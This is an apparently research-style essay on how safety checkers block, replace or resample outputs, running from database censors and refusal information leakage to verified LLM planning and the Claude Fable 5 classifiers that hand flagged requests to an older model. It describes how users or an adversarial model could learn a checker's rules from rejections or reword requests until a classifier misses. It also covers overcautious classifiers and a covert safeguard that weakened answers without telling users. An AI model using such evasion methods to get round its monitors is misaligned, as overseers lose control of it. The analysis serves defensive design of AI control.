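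A censor that can both lie and refuse lies when only the true answer would be harmful and refuses when both answers would be. Its refusals do not depend on which answer is true, so they reveal nothing about it, as with simulatable auditing. The censor also has to protect only the individual secrets. However, honest users receive both refusals and false answers.

The order of the questions also affects the answers. If the employer asks about cancer first, this third censor lies and says no. It then truthfully denies AIDS, and must then deny that the applicant has either disease.

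The refusing censor kept both diagnoses secret in the technical sense, but it still confirmed that the applicant has one of two serious diseases. An employer might reject the applicant on that basis alone. To prevent this, the policy would have to list "cancer or AIDS" as a separate secret.

### A possible explanation may be an unlikely one

Many databases are incomplete, and missing information can help hide a secret. In *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005), an employer asks whether a job applicant has cancer. One censor answers "no" if the applicant does not have cancer, and refuses to answer if the applicant does or if the database has no information. Healthy applicants benefit because the database can confirm that they do not have cancer. An employer who gets a refusal cannot be certain that the applicant has cancer, because the record might be blank.

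When the censor refuses, the employer could still be fairly sure that the applicant has cancer. Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants, 20 have cancer and 5 have blank records. The censor refuses in those 25 cases, and in 80% of them the applicant has cancer. This meets the formal standard, which requires only that an innocent explanation be possible, however unlikely. Bonatti and colleagues mention a later method by Biskup and others that refuses answers in order to keep the probability of each secret below a set threshold, which seems closer to what an applicant would want.

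### Lies that later answers expose

A false answer protects a secret only if it fits everything else the user learns. Suppose, adapting an abstract example from Bonatti and colleagues, that a government database has to hide that an employee named Olsen is the only spy on the staff. A user asks whether there are any spies on the staff, and the database truthfully answers yes, since this does not identify anyone. The user then asks for the spies' names and gets an empty list, which contradicts the first answer.

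The two answers cannot both be honest, so a user who knows that the database hides only Olsen's name can conclude that he is the spy. If there had been a second spy whom the policy did not protect, the list would have contained that person's name, and the answers would have matched those from a database in which Olsen was not a spy.

Extra caution can cause the same problem. Suppose the secret is that Bob is both a minor and a convicted criminal. The database could safely disclose either fact without the other. One cautious method confirms only what it could confirm under every safe choice of what to hide. It produces these answers:

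1. Is Bob a minor or a convicted criminal? Yes.
2. Is he a minor? No.
3. Is he a convicted criminal? No.

The answers contradict each other, and a user who knows the method can work out that both facts are true. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) reports a similar limit. Its cautious method is guaranteed to keep secrets when questions join conditions with "and", but not when they use "or".

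As a remedy, Bonatti and colleagues propose answering every question from a single version of the data that contains no secrets. The system chooses this version as the questions arrive, and gives true answers for as long as it can. In Bob's case, it would answer yes, yes and no, which fits a minor with a clean record. In Olsen's case, it would have to deny from the start that there are any spies. They have proved that the method is secure but have not yet implemented it.

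### When the user can change the data

Lies are harder to maintain when users can also change the database. *Controlled Query Evaluation and Inference-free View Updates* (Biskup, Seiler and Weibert) shows that rejecting a change can reveal a secret. Suppose a database does not allow an aircraft to have both a passenger booking and a secret mission. If it rejects a clerk's booking for this reason, the clerk can infer that the aircraft has a secret mission.

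Their solution is to report that the booking succeeded while leaving the database unchanged. The censor adds the false booking to its log, so if the clerk later asks whether the aircraft has a booking, the answer is yes. The deception can continue indefinitely within the database, but it ends at the airport when the passengers arrive. The proof covers only what users can learn from the database.

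Databases with several levels of security clearance have a related problem. If a user with low clearance tries to add a record that already exists at a secret level, a rejection would reveal that the secret record exists. Biskup and colleagues explain that such databases accept the new record and keep both versions. This protects the secret but may leave the database with two conflicting accounts of the same thing.

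### Rewriting a question or rejecting it

A database can also change the query instead of the answer. It adds conditions so that the query covers only the records the user may see, then runs it normally. *Access Control by Query Modification* (Byun, 2004) traces this idea to a 1974 paper by Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong.

Suppose a doctor may see only her own patients' records and asks how many patients the hospital has. The database limits the query to her patients without telling her and returns 40, although the hospital has 4,000. This reveals nothing about the other patients, because it depends only on records she can already see, but it is the wrong answer to her question.

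Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues (2004), in *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control*, call silent rewriting the Truman model, after the film about a man who doesn't know that his town is a television set. In the non-Truman model, the database either runs a query unchanged or rejects it. It would reject the doctor's query, which is less convenient for her than getting a number but cannot mislead her about the size of the hospital.

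Rejecting a query reveals nothing about the data if the decision depends only on the query and the user's permissions, but a rule that ignores the data can be stricter than necessary. Suppose employees may see progress reports only for their own projects, and one of them asks who has reported progress on both of two projects. A rule that ignores the data has to reject the query, because she might not work on both. A database that looked up her projects could accept the query when she works on both. Its rejections would then depend on the data, which is harmless here because she knows which projects are hers. Rejections that depended on something she did not know could leak it, as in the example of the bonuses.

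### How much information a refusal can carry

Information theory puts a ceiling on this kind of leak. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a signal fires with probability p, it carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. For a checker that refuses 1% of questions, this is 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.081 bits per question. Over 1,000 questions, the refusals can reveal at most about 81 bits.

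Counting the possible patterns of refusals gives a similar figure. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to distribute ten refusals among 1,000 questions. Identifying one takes about 78 bits, so the pattern cannot convey more than that.

The ceiling does not measure how useful the leaked bits are. In the bonus example, a refusal had a one-in-three chance, so the signal carried at most 0.92 bits, but it could still reveal c exactly. If a user learns 81 bits of a 128-bit encryption key, 2⁴⁷ possible keys remain, which a computer making a billion guesses per second could try in about 39 hours. But 81 bits about a checker's random errors might be worthless.

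The actual leak can also be far below the ceiling. If a simulatable auditor refuses half of all questions, the formula allows a leak of one bit per question, but the refusals reveal nothing because the user could predict every one.

The ceiling applies to a hostile user only if the 1% refusal rate holds for that user's questions. A 1% average over ordinary users doesn't protect the secret, because a hostile user can choose questions that have an even chance of refusal and learn up to one bit from each. A hard limit on refusals is more reliable. If the system ends the session at the tenth refusal, the 81-bit ceiling holds for up to 1,000 questions, whatever the user asks.

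The same calculation applies to a coding assistant. With Claude Code's limit of twenty rejections in a session, the pattern of rejections over 1,000 actions could reveal at most about 141 bits. If a checker also chose a reason for each rejection from a list of 16, the reasons could add up to four bits each, or 80 bits for twenty rejections.

### When a substitute leaks less than a refusal

A substitute leaks nothing if the user could have seen the same thing without an intervention. The lying censor meets this condition for the applicant with cancer, because a healthy applicant's record would have produced the same three answers. A refusal is always visible, so it avoids leaking only if the user could have predicted it.

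In the database proofs, an answer is a yes, a no or a list. The proofs do not cover an answer's style or timing, either of which could reveal that a language model's output had been replaced. A patch from a weaker fallback model might use different variable names, for example, or arrive two seconds late because the system had to call a second model.

Even an unreliable clue leaks information. Suppose a checker replaces 1% of outputs, and an observer has a test that flags 90% of the replacements but also 5% of the original outputs. A flagged output has only a 15% chance of being a replacement. The test still reveals up to about 0.033 bits per output, or 33 bits over 1,000 outputs, compared with 81 bits if every replacement were obvious.

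Returning every output after the same delay would hide the difference in timing, and passing every output through the same rewriting program could reduce the difference in style. Both measures make the service slower or worse for honest users. Hidden substitution can also mislead them, which is a concern for commercial AI services such as Claude Fable 5, where Anthropic hid interventions from users.

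A substitution is probably harder to hide from the untrusted model than from its user. Someone who queries a database usually does not know the true answer, so they may not notice a false one, but a coding assistant may be able to compare the deployed code with the code it proposed.

Simulatable auditing suggests, by inference from databases, that the company could decide when to intervene based on the task alone, before the assistant proposes anything. For example, it could assign every change to the payment system to a trusted programmer. The assistant would learn that it can't work on payments, but nothing about how the checker judges code. As with the bonuses, the company would lose many harmless proposals, and it would still need a checker that reads the code for every other task.

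## Language-model plans that are rejected, redrawn or handed over

When a checker has to read each proposal, the safety of resampling depends mainly on how good the checker is. Some of the clearest measurements come from planning puzzles, because a program can check a plan exactly.

### GPT-4 and the blocks

In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. Each action has preconditions. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. The program VAL checks a plan by following its actions in order, testing each one's preconditions, and confirming that the plan reaches the goal. VAL is *sound*, meaning it never accepts an invalid plan.

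Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested GPT-4 on 100 of these problems, and its first plan was valid for 40. They then let it retry after each rejection, for up to 15 rounds, with two different checkers. One was VAL, which reported the first error in each rejected plan, and the other was GPT-4 itself, which judged each plan and gave reasons for each rejection.

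| Checker | Valid plan accepted | Invalid plan accepted | No plan accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first plan only) | 40 | 60 | – |
| VAL | 88 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | 54 | 38 | 8 |

With VAL, the operator knows which 12 problems remain unsolved and can give them to someone else. When GPT-4 judged the plans instead, 41% of those it accepted were invalid, and nothing distinguished them from the valid ones.

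Samani and Atkeson point out that the 40% measures GPT-4 as a planner, while the 88% measures the whole loop. An operator who recorded only the 88% would overrate the model and might remove the validator that produced most of the success.

### What redrawing does with a weak judge

The plan validator VAL never accepts an invalid plan, so extra attempts take more time but don't reduce safety. With a checker that sometimes accepts invalid plans, each extra attempt raises the risk that one gets through.

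GPT-4, acting as the judge, accepted 38 of the 45 invalid final plans. That rate is a poor measure of its overall accuracy because the loop stopped as soon as it accepted a plan, so most of the final plans were ones it had accepted. The loop used 3.48 plans per problem on average, or 348 in total, so GPT-4 must have rejected 256. If all of those were invalid, it missed only 13% of the invalid plans it checked.

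In a follow-up, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested GPT-4 as a judge of 500 Blocksworld plans. It accepted 19% of the invalid plans and rejected 15% of the valid ones. A judge with those error rates that saw only the first plans and blocked the ones it rejected would have passed about 34 valid plans and 11 invalid ones. Redrawing passed 54 valid and 38 invalid plans, so the extra attempts added roughly 20 valid plans and 27 invalid ones. This comparison mixes two experiments, and GPT-4 was not trying to fool the judge.

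A weak judge can also make a system nearly useless. In graph colouring, the model has to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. When it judged its own answers, its success rate fell from 16% to 2%, because it rejected correct answers and then ran out of attempts.

### Does a reason help more than a bare rejection?

Valmeekam and his co-authors also varied the feedback GPT-4 received after VAL rejected a plan. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems when the feedback was only that the plan was invalid, and 43 of 50 when it also included either the first error or all the errors. They concluded that the added detail made little difference, but a sample of 50 is too small to rule out a large effect.

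Stechly and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 problems from each of four puzzles, always with a sound checker. The table gives the percentage of problems GPT-4 solved. In the last column, GPT-4 received the original question again each time, with no record of its failures.

| Puzzle | One attempt | Bare rejection | Rejection with first error | Same question, up to 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
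| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 4 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Game of 24 (an arithmetic puzzle) | 5 | 36 | 38 | 28 |

Giving a reason for the rejection helped a great deal in ordinary Blocksworld and hardly at all elsewhere. Asking again without feedback did about as well as a bare rejection, and asking up to 25 times beat every kind of feedback in all the puzzles except ordinary Blocksworld. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker.

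Feedback plays a larger role in research on newer models, but not all detail helps. *MathConstruct* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini on problems that ask for a mathematical object with given properties. The model scored 60.54% with feedback from the program that reads the answers, and 66.94% when an exact checker described its mistakes. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026), models wrote programs for a problem in numerical mathematics. An external checker accepted 55% of the programs when the models received full measurements of earlier attempts, 26.7% when they received only structural information, and 16.7% when they had no record of earlier attempts.

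In contrast, *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) found that adding concrete counterexamples to the prompt did not improve results and often made them worse, especially for smaller models, probably because models lose track of relevant information in long prompts. The system already listed the statements that the checker had disproved, so the counterexamples made the prompt longer but added little useful information.

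The risk of telling a model why its plan was rejected depends on whether the rules are secret. In Blocksworld, the prompt contains all the rules, so the model learns nothing it could not have worked out when a message names the one it broke, just as a database user learns nothing from a predictable refusal. The tests in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) are fallible, and each way of failing one has its own message explaining the failure. An adversarial model could presumably use these messages to work out what each test overlooks.

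### Planning since GPT-4

The GPT-4 results are now out of date, for both planning and judging plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, judge its own plans. On problems with three to five blocks, its success rate rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with an exact validator.

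Much of the improvement came from the judge's instructions, which were to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check them and write out the resulting state. On problems with up to seven blocks, a judge with these instructions raised the success rate from about 56% to 79.5%, while a judge asked only for a general step-by-step evaluation raised it to 57.5%. When the prompt also included worked examples, taking a majority vote of five judgements raised the rate to 84.6%.

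Invalid plans that the judge accepted were still the most common error. The gap between the self-judged loop's 89.3% and the exact validator's 91.5% therefore understates the difference in safety, because the 8.5% of problems left unsolved with the validator are known to be unsolved, while many of the self-judged loop's failures probably look like successes.

Planning itself has improved even more. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. Across eight kinds of task, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 problems, GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 international competition, solved 234.

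These results also suggest how well replacement could work. Gemini solved all 45 problems in one domain where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 of 45 in another where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Adding up the better score in each domain gives 279. A system that checked Gemini's plans with VAL and handed each failure to Scorpion Maidu would solve at least that many problems, more than either planner alone, without needing a second plan from Gemini. VAL could also check the replacement plans.

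### Four responses for agents that use tools

Agents that run code or move objects need a checker that acts between steps. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing such checks. Each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response. For example, when a household robot is about to pour a liquid, one rule stops it if the target is not on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants.

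A rule can use any of four responses:

- **Stop.** The system ends the task, which is a block.
- **Ask a person.** The user decides whether the action goes ahead.
- **Run a fixed action.** The system carries out an action that the rule's author chose in advance, which is a replacement.
- **Request a revision.** The model learns which rule it broke and plans another action, which is resampling.

With the rules, the household robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks, compared with up to 79% without them, depending on the type of hazard. Its completion rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, so it failed about one in every 13 safe tasks that it would otherwise have completed.

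However, Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test set. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the cases, the rules caught only about 71% of the hazards. The perfect result therefore depends on someone anticipating the danger.

When the rules flagged a program that a code-running agent had written, a person decided whether to run it. Given 750 risky instructions, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run, so blocking every flagged program would have produced 58 false alarms. The rules did not flag the other 89 programs. In 58 of those, the agent had not written the flaw that the instruction asked for, which leaves up to 31 misses. The researchers examined each program carefully. Ordinary users would probably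 do worse, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's experiment when they approved most of the dangerous commands.

For self-driving software, the rules triggered fixed actions, such as keeping a greater distance from the vehicle ahead. The car then obeyed the rules in every run of eight scenarios. In two of those scenarios, the car had originally failed by stopping behind an obstacle and staying there, so a rule that only stopped the car would not have helped.

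Samani and Atkeson describe a robot planner called KnowNo that is more selective about when it asks a person for help. A language model scores several possible actions, and the robot asks unless exactly one scores above a threshold. KnowNo's designers set the threshold using instructions whose correct actions they already knew. This limits the failure rate to a level the user chooses, provided that new instructions resemble the earlier ones. The guarantee would probably not hold for an adversarial model, which could give a harmful action a high score and every other action a low one, so that the robot never asked.

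### The missing operating region and fallback

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) argues that systems built on large general-purpose models typically still lack three things that make runtime assurance work for machines: a certified operating region (the equivalent of the recoverable states in Simplex), a verified fallback and a formal switching rule.

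The design that Ramnauth and colleagues have used for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools shows why formal guarantees are hard to provide. A second component, the observer, scores each proposed reply before the user receives it. If a reply to a frustrated user should score at least 0.50 for empathy, with a tolerance of 0.05, the observer accepts a reply that scores 0.47 and rejects one that scores 0.21. After a rejection, it can request another reply, up to a limited number of times, or use a prepared one. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that this process gives no formal guarantee, because the scores are only estimates.

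The prepared reply may also be unsafe. In one example, a user tells a mental-health assistant that nobody would care if he disappeared. A kind suggestion to get some rest might pass checks on tone and explicit content but still be dangerous. Silence could be worse. A fighter pilot can nearly always avoid danger by pulling up, but such a conversation may have no reply that is safe regardless of what came before. A weaker model can take over, as an older one does for Claude Fable 5, but its good record doesn't prove that its replies will be safe.

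Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, add that no single check can establish that an agent is safe, because some of the necessary information arrives later. Their example is a care robot instructed to visit three rooms. A checker can compare the plan with the home's policies before the robot sets off, but it can't predict that a medical procedure will close one of the rooms or that a resident will step into the corridor. They propose separate checks on the plan, the surroundings and the movements, with fallbacks such as dropping part of the plan or handing over to a human.

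Their guarantees are probabilities. If the three layers work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all of them work is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

even if their failures are related. Three layers at 99% give at least 97%, which would still allow up to 30 failures in 1,000 tasks. Estimating these probabilities for language-model agents is an open problem, and engineers would have to repeat the work whenever the model changed.

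Bensalem and colleagues concede that a safety layer could meet its guarantee by blocking every action. They cite VeriGuard, which checks an agent's actions against a formally verified policy, as evidence that safety need not sacrifice so much usefulness. VeriGuard brought the success rate of attacks close to zero without substantially reducing the number of tasks completed.

### Where exact checks exist

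The argument is too broad if it covers every use of a language model. In Blocksworld, the rules define exactly which plans are acceptable, VAL rejects plans that break them, and the blocks stay where they are while the model tries again. Leaving the blocks in place is a verified fallback, although it makes no progress on the task.

Mathematical proofs can also be checked and rejected without doing any damage. In *Reliable Proof Generation with LLMs via Analogical Retrieval and Symbolic Verification* (2025), a program checks each geometry proof, reports the first error and lets the model try again. The program does not need the correct answer, because it tests only whether the model's answer follows from the steps.

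With exact checks, a system can even correct a model's text. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* asks a model for statements that remain true throughout a loop in a program. If a statement doesn't lead to a proof, the system splits it into parts, checks each one, and keeps those it can prove.

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, extends this approach to office work such as checking healthcare bills. The agents can only propose changes to the shared records. A central program, which can see all the records, makes a change only if every stated rule would still hold. Suppose two agents share a $100,000 budget, and one proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase is allowed alone, but together they cost $105,000, so the program accepts one and rejects the other. Sterling uses type theory, a branch of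 logic that classifies what programs can do, to prove that the rules always hold, even if the agents are hostile.

Here the certified region is the set of records that satisfy the rules, and the fallback is to leave the records unchanged. This fallback is safe only for rules that the passage of time cannot break. That may exclude the timing rules in Sterling's second example, the disclosure of security flaws. The proof also does not protect against a badly chosen rule, which the program will enforce like any other.

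Writing the exact check can be the hardest part. *MathConstruct* reports that in early tests language models could not write correct checkers for its problems, so people had to supply them. Even people could not supply an exact check for a rule against harming the online shop's customers, because that rule has no precise definition.

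## Claude Fable 5, which hands flagged requests to an older model

No exact check can tell whether a question about viruses comes from a medical student or from someone who wants to make a weapon. Anthropic faced such questions when it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on 9 June 2026. It applied replacement on a commercial scale by having a weaker model answer any request that a checker flags.

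The suspected adversary here is the user. The checker is mainly meant to stop hostile users from getting Fable 5's help, not to stop Fable 5 from pursuing its own aims. Leakage therefore means information the user can learn about the checker.

Fable 5 has a twin, Mythos 5, which is the same model with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. In Fable 5, the checkers are *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and stop the main model from responding. At launch, as Anthropic explained, they sent three kinds of request to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model:

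- requests related to cybersecurity
- most requests related to biology and chemistry
- requests that looked like *distillation*, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

Users received a notice each time. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average included sessions from many people who never asked about biology. The day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

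### A replacement in the apps, a block for developers

What happens after a flag depends on how the user reaches the model. The table draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which covers the model's tests and safeguards, and a later help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

| Where the request comes from | What happens after a flag | Response |
|---|---|---|
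| Anthropic's apps, by default | Opus answers and the user gets a notice | Replace |
| Anthropic's apps, with automatic switching off | The conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model | Block |
| A developer's own software, by default | The request fails, and the software receives the category of the refusal | Block |
| A developer's own software, with fallback switched on | A chosen fallback model answers, and the response records the change | Replace |

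After a switch in the apps, Opus handles the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back. In engineering terms, the switch is latched, and the user, who is the suspected adversary, can reset it. The classifiers check every request, so a user who returns to Fable 5 with the flagged text still in the conversation may trigger another switch. If they checked only once, letting the user change back would be reckless.

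The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A user can lose access to Fable 5 because of a web page the model opened, so a flag is weak evidence about the user's intentions.

Anthropic charges for some refused requests, even when the model has produced nothing, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It does this only for biology, distillation and frontier AI development, where its false alarm rates are lowest. At the launch price of $10 per million input tokens (words or parts of words), a refused request of 1,000 tokens would cost one cent, and 10,000 of them would cost $100, which a well-funded attacker could easily afford. However, Anthropic also keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests.

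### Why a weaker model can serve as the fallback

Nobody has proved that Opus 4.8 gives only safe answers. The case for using it is that anyone could already use it directly, so a hostile user who gets its answer instead of Fable 5's should gain nothing new.

Tests of Fable 5.1, which replaced Fable 5 in September, support this for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers fired consistently on every test of hacking ability, so the product performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that it gave users no additional hacking ability, but that conclusion applies only to requests that the classifiers catch.

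The fallback only has to be weaker at the dangerous task, so it can be a newer model. Since August, flagged biology requests have gone to Opus 5, which came out after Fable 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8.

A less capable model may also be less careful. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a passage from the Fable 5.1 system card reporting that the product with its fallbacks measured slightly less aligned than the main model alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that the main model would have refused. Blocking those requests would have been safer than handing them to another model. However, Opus has its own safeguards, which can refuse a request that Fable's classifiers have handed over.

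### A safeguard that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 had a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic disclosed in the 319-page system card but not in its announcement. It applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing chips for them.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording. Fable 5 would keep answering these requests itself, but less effectively, and the user would not be told. Anthropic listed three possible methods:

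- changing the prompt before the model receives it
- using *steering vectors*, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction
- fine-tuning a small part of the model.

The result was a replacement that looked like the original, much like a database that lies to protect a secret.

Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical measure would also restrict the people most willing to break them.

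It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still be large. If they sent an average amount of traffic and received all the weakened answers, at least 30% of their requests would have been affected. Large AI developers probably send far more than average, which would lower that share.

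The protests began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology already did.

### Why Anthropic hid it

Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly with very few false alarms. Anthropic now calls this the wrong trade-off.

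The reasoning about probing is sound, and the arithmetic is like that of repeated draws, except that the user does the resampling. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of the possible wordings of a harmful request. A user who gets a notice after every failure can keep rewording the request until no notice appears. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. To reduce that probability to about 1%, the classifier would have to miss only 0.01% of wordings, and a classifier that strict will usually reject more harmless requests too.

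If the safeguard is hidden, the same user gets 100 answers and no notices, and has to work out which answer came from the model at full strength. This is harder, but someone who asks for training code, for example, can run it and measure how well it works. A bad result might still come from an ordinary mistake rather than the safeguard.

The argument would apply equally to cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could do more immediate damage, yet Anthropic made its safeguards in those fields visible from the start. One possible reason is that a secretly weakened answer could harm honest users. A security engineer given a deliberately incomplete list of flaws might leave a server open to attack, while a weakened answer about AI training would usually waste time and money.

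Making the safeguard visible probably made the model less useful to some honest users. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might get more false alarms while the company refined the classifiers.

The trade-off would be different if the suspected adversary were the model, because the system could tell users about every replacement and try to hide it only from the model. It would not have to deceive honest users. This is an inference from Anthropic's case, and the model might still notice the replacement.

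### The critics' case

Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, even frustrating ones, and asked why AI research did not get a visible filter too. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without his knowledge "categorically misaligned" and wrote that he could not trust Fable 5 for his own work. After the reversal, he praised Anthropic for acting quickly but said the change did not fully restore trust.

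A simple calculation shows why the secrecy was a problem even for researchers whose requests were rarely affected. Suppose the safeguard weakens 1% of a researcher's requests. A weakened answer is bad 80% of the time, and a normal one 10% of the time. When the researcher gets a bad answer, the chance that the safeguard caused it is

0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099) ≈ 7%.

The other 93% of bad answers are ordinary mistakes, but the researcher can't tell which are which. If she is comparing two training methods and one does worse, she can't rule out that Fable 5 weakened the code for it. Understanding AI reports related worries that the restrictions would prevent academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest.

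Secrecy also makes false alarms harder to fix. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards, but users cannot report an intervention they did not notice.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself, so a notice did not satisfy them. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. Willison welcomed the notices but thought it would be much better to drop the category entirely. If a restriction on AI research works, it protects Anthropic's lead equally well whether it is visible or hidden, so the dispute about power is separate from the choice between a visible and a hidden response.

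### How the safeguards changed

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass exposed no ability unique to Fable 5, since weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same software flaws. If so, the bypass gave users nothing they could not have got from the fallback model. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

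According to the same announcement, Anthropic gives the classifiers a *safety margin* by setting them to reject some requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only other harmless material. Anthropic had already made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The designers of the ground-collision system Auto GCAS were under the opposite pressure, to avoid false alarms, because a single false recovery could have led pilots to switch it off. With Fable 5, a single reported miss, which Anthropic described as minor, led to every user losing access to the model for almost three weeks. A company in that position has a strong reason to accept more false alarms.

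In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards, which at launch had blocked almost every biology question. Staff rewrote the rules that define acceptable content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks, the requests handed to the weaker model, fell by about 85% in the company's tests. If the new classifier still catches everything the old one was right to catch, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were false alarms.

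The announcement gives no miss rate, so it is unclear whether the change made the model less safe. Anthropic says only that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful material and on dual-use material, which has both beneficial and harmful uses.

The change mainly helps students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the fallback model, because it is often impossible to tell a request's purpose from its content. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. For such work, Anthropic is starting to check the person instead of the request, and gives verified researchers access with looser safeguards.

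Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise filter, instead of using the broad one, would have delayed the release by weeks or months. So many false alarms were acceptable partly because a flagged user still got an answer from a capable model. If every flag had meant a refusal, a filter that caught "What is protein?" would have been much harder to defend. Even so, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) mentions handovers that stopped users' sessions in the middle of a task.

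Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with looser cybersecurity safeguards. MacRumors (2026) reports that users of the coding assistant Claude Code should get about 60% fewer false alarms. Anthropic also changed its policy to let the model look for security flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where the search is more often a step in an attack. The fall in interventions therefore reflects both a more permissive policy and a more accurate checker. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

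### What the fallback costs in benchmark scores

Independent testers had to decide how to score questions that Fable 5 did not answer itself. Vals AI, a testing company, scored these questions two ways. The figures come from *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a review of the outside tests in June.

| Test | Flagged questions go to Opus 4.8 | Flagged questions count as failed |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
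| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score hardly changes because few of its questions trigger the classifiers. On the science test, the choice moves Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The 37.6-percentage-point difference comes from questions that the classifiers flagged and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, which would have earned no credit under a plain block.

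Replacement looks so good on this test partly because Opus 4.8 is also very good at answering science questions. It lowers performance more on tasks where the main model has a larger lead. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards handed work to Opus 4.8, sometimes partway through. These flagged tasks were different and may have been harder or easier, so the drop from 22.8% does not measure the effect of switching exactly.

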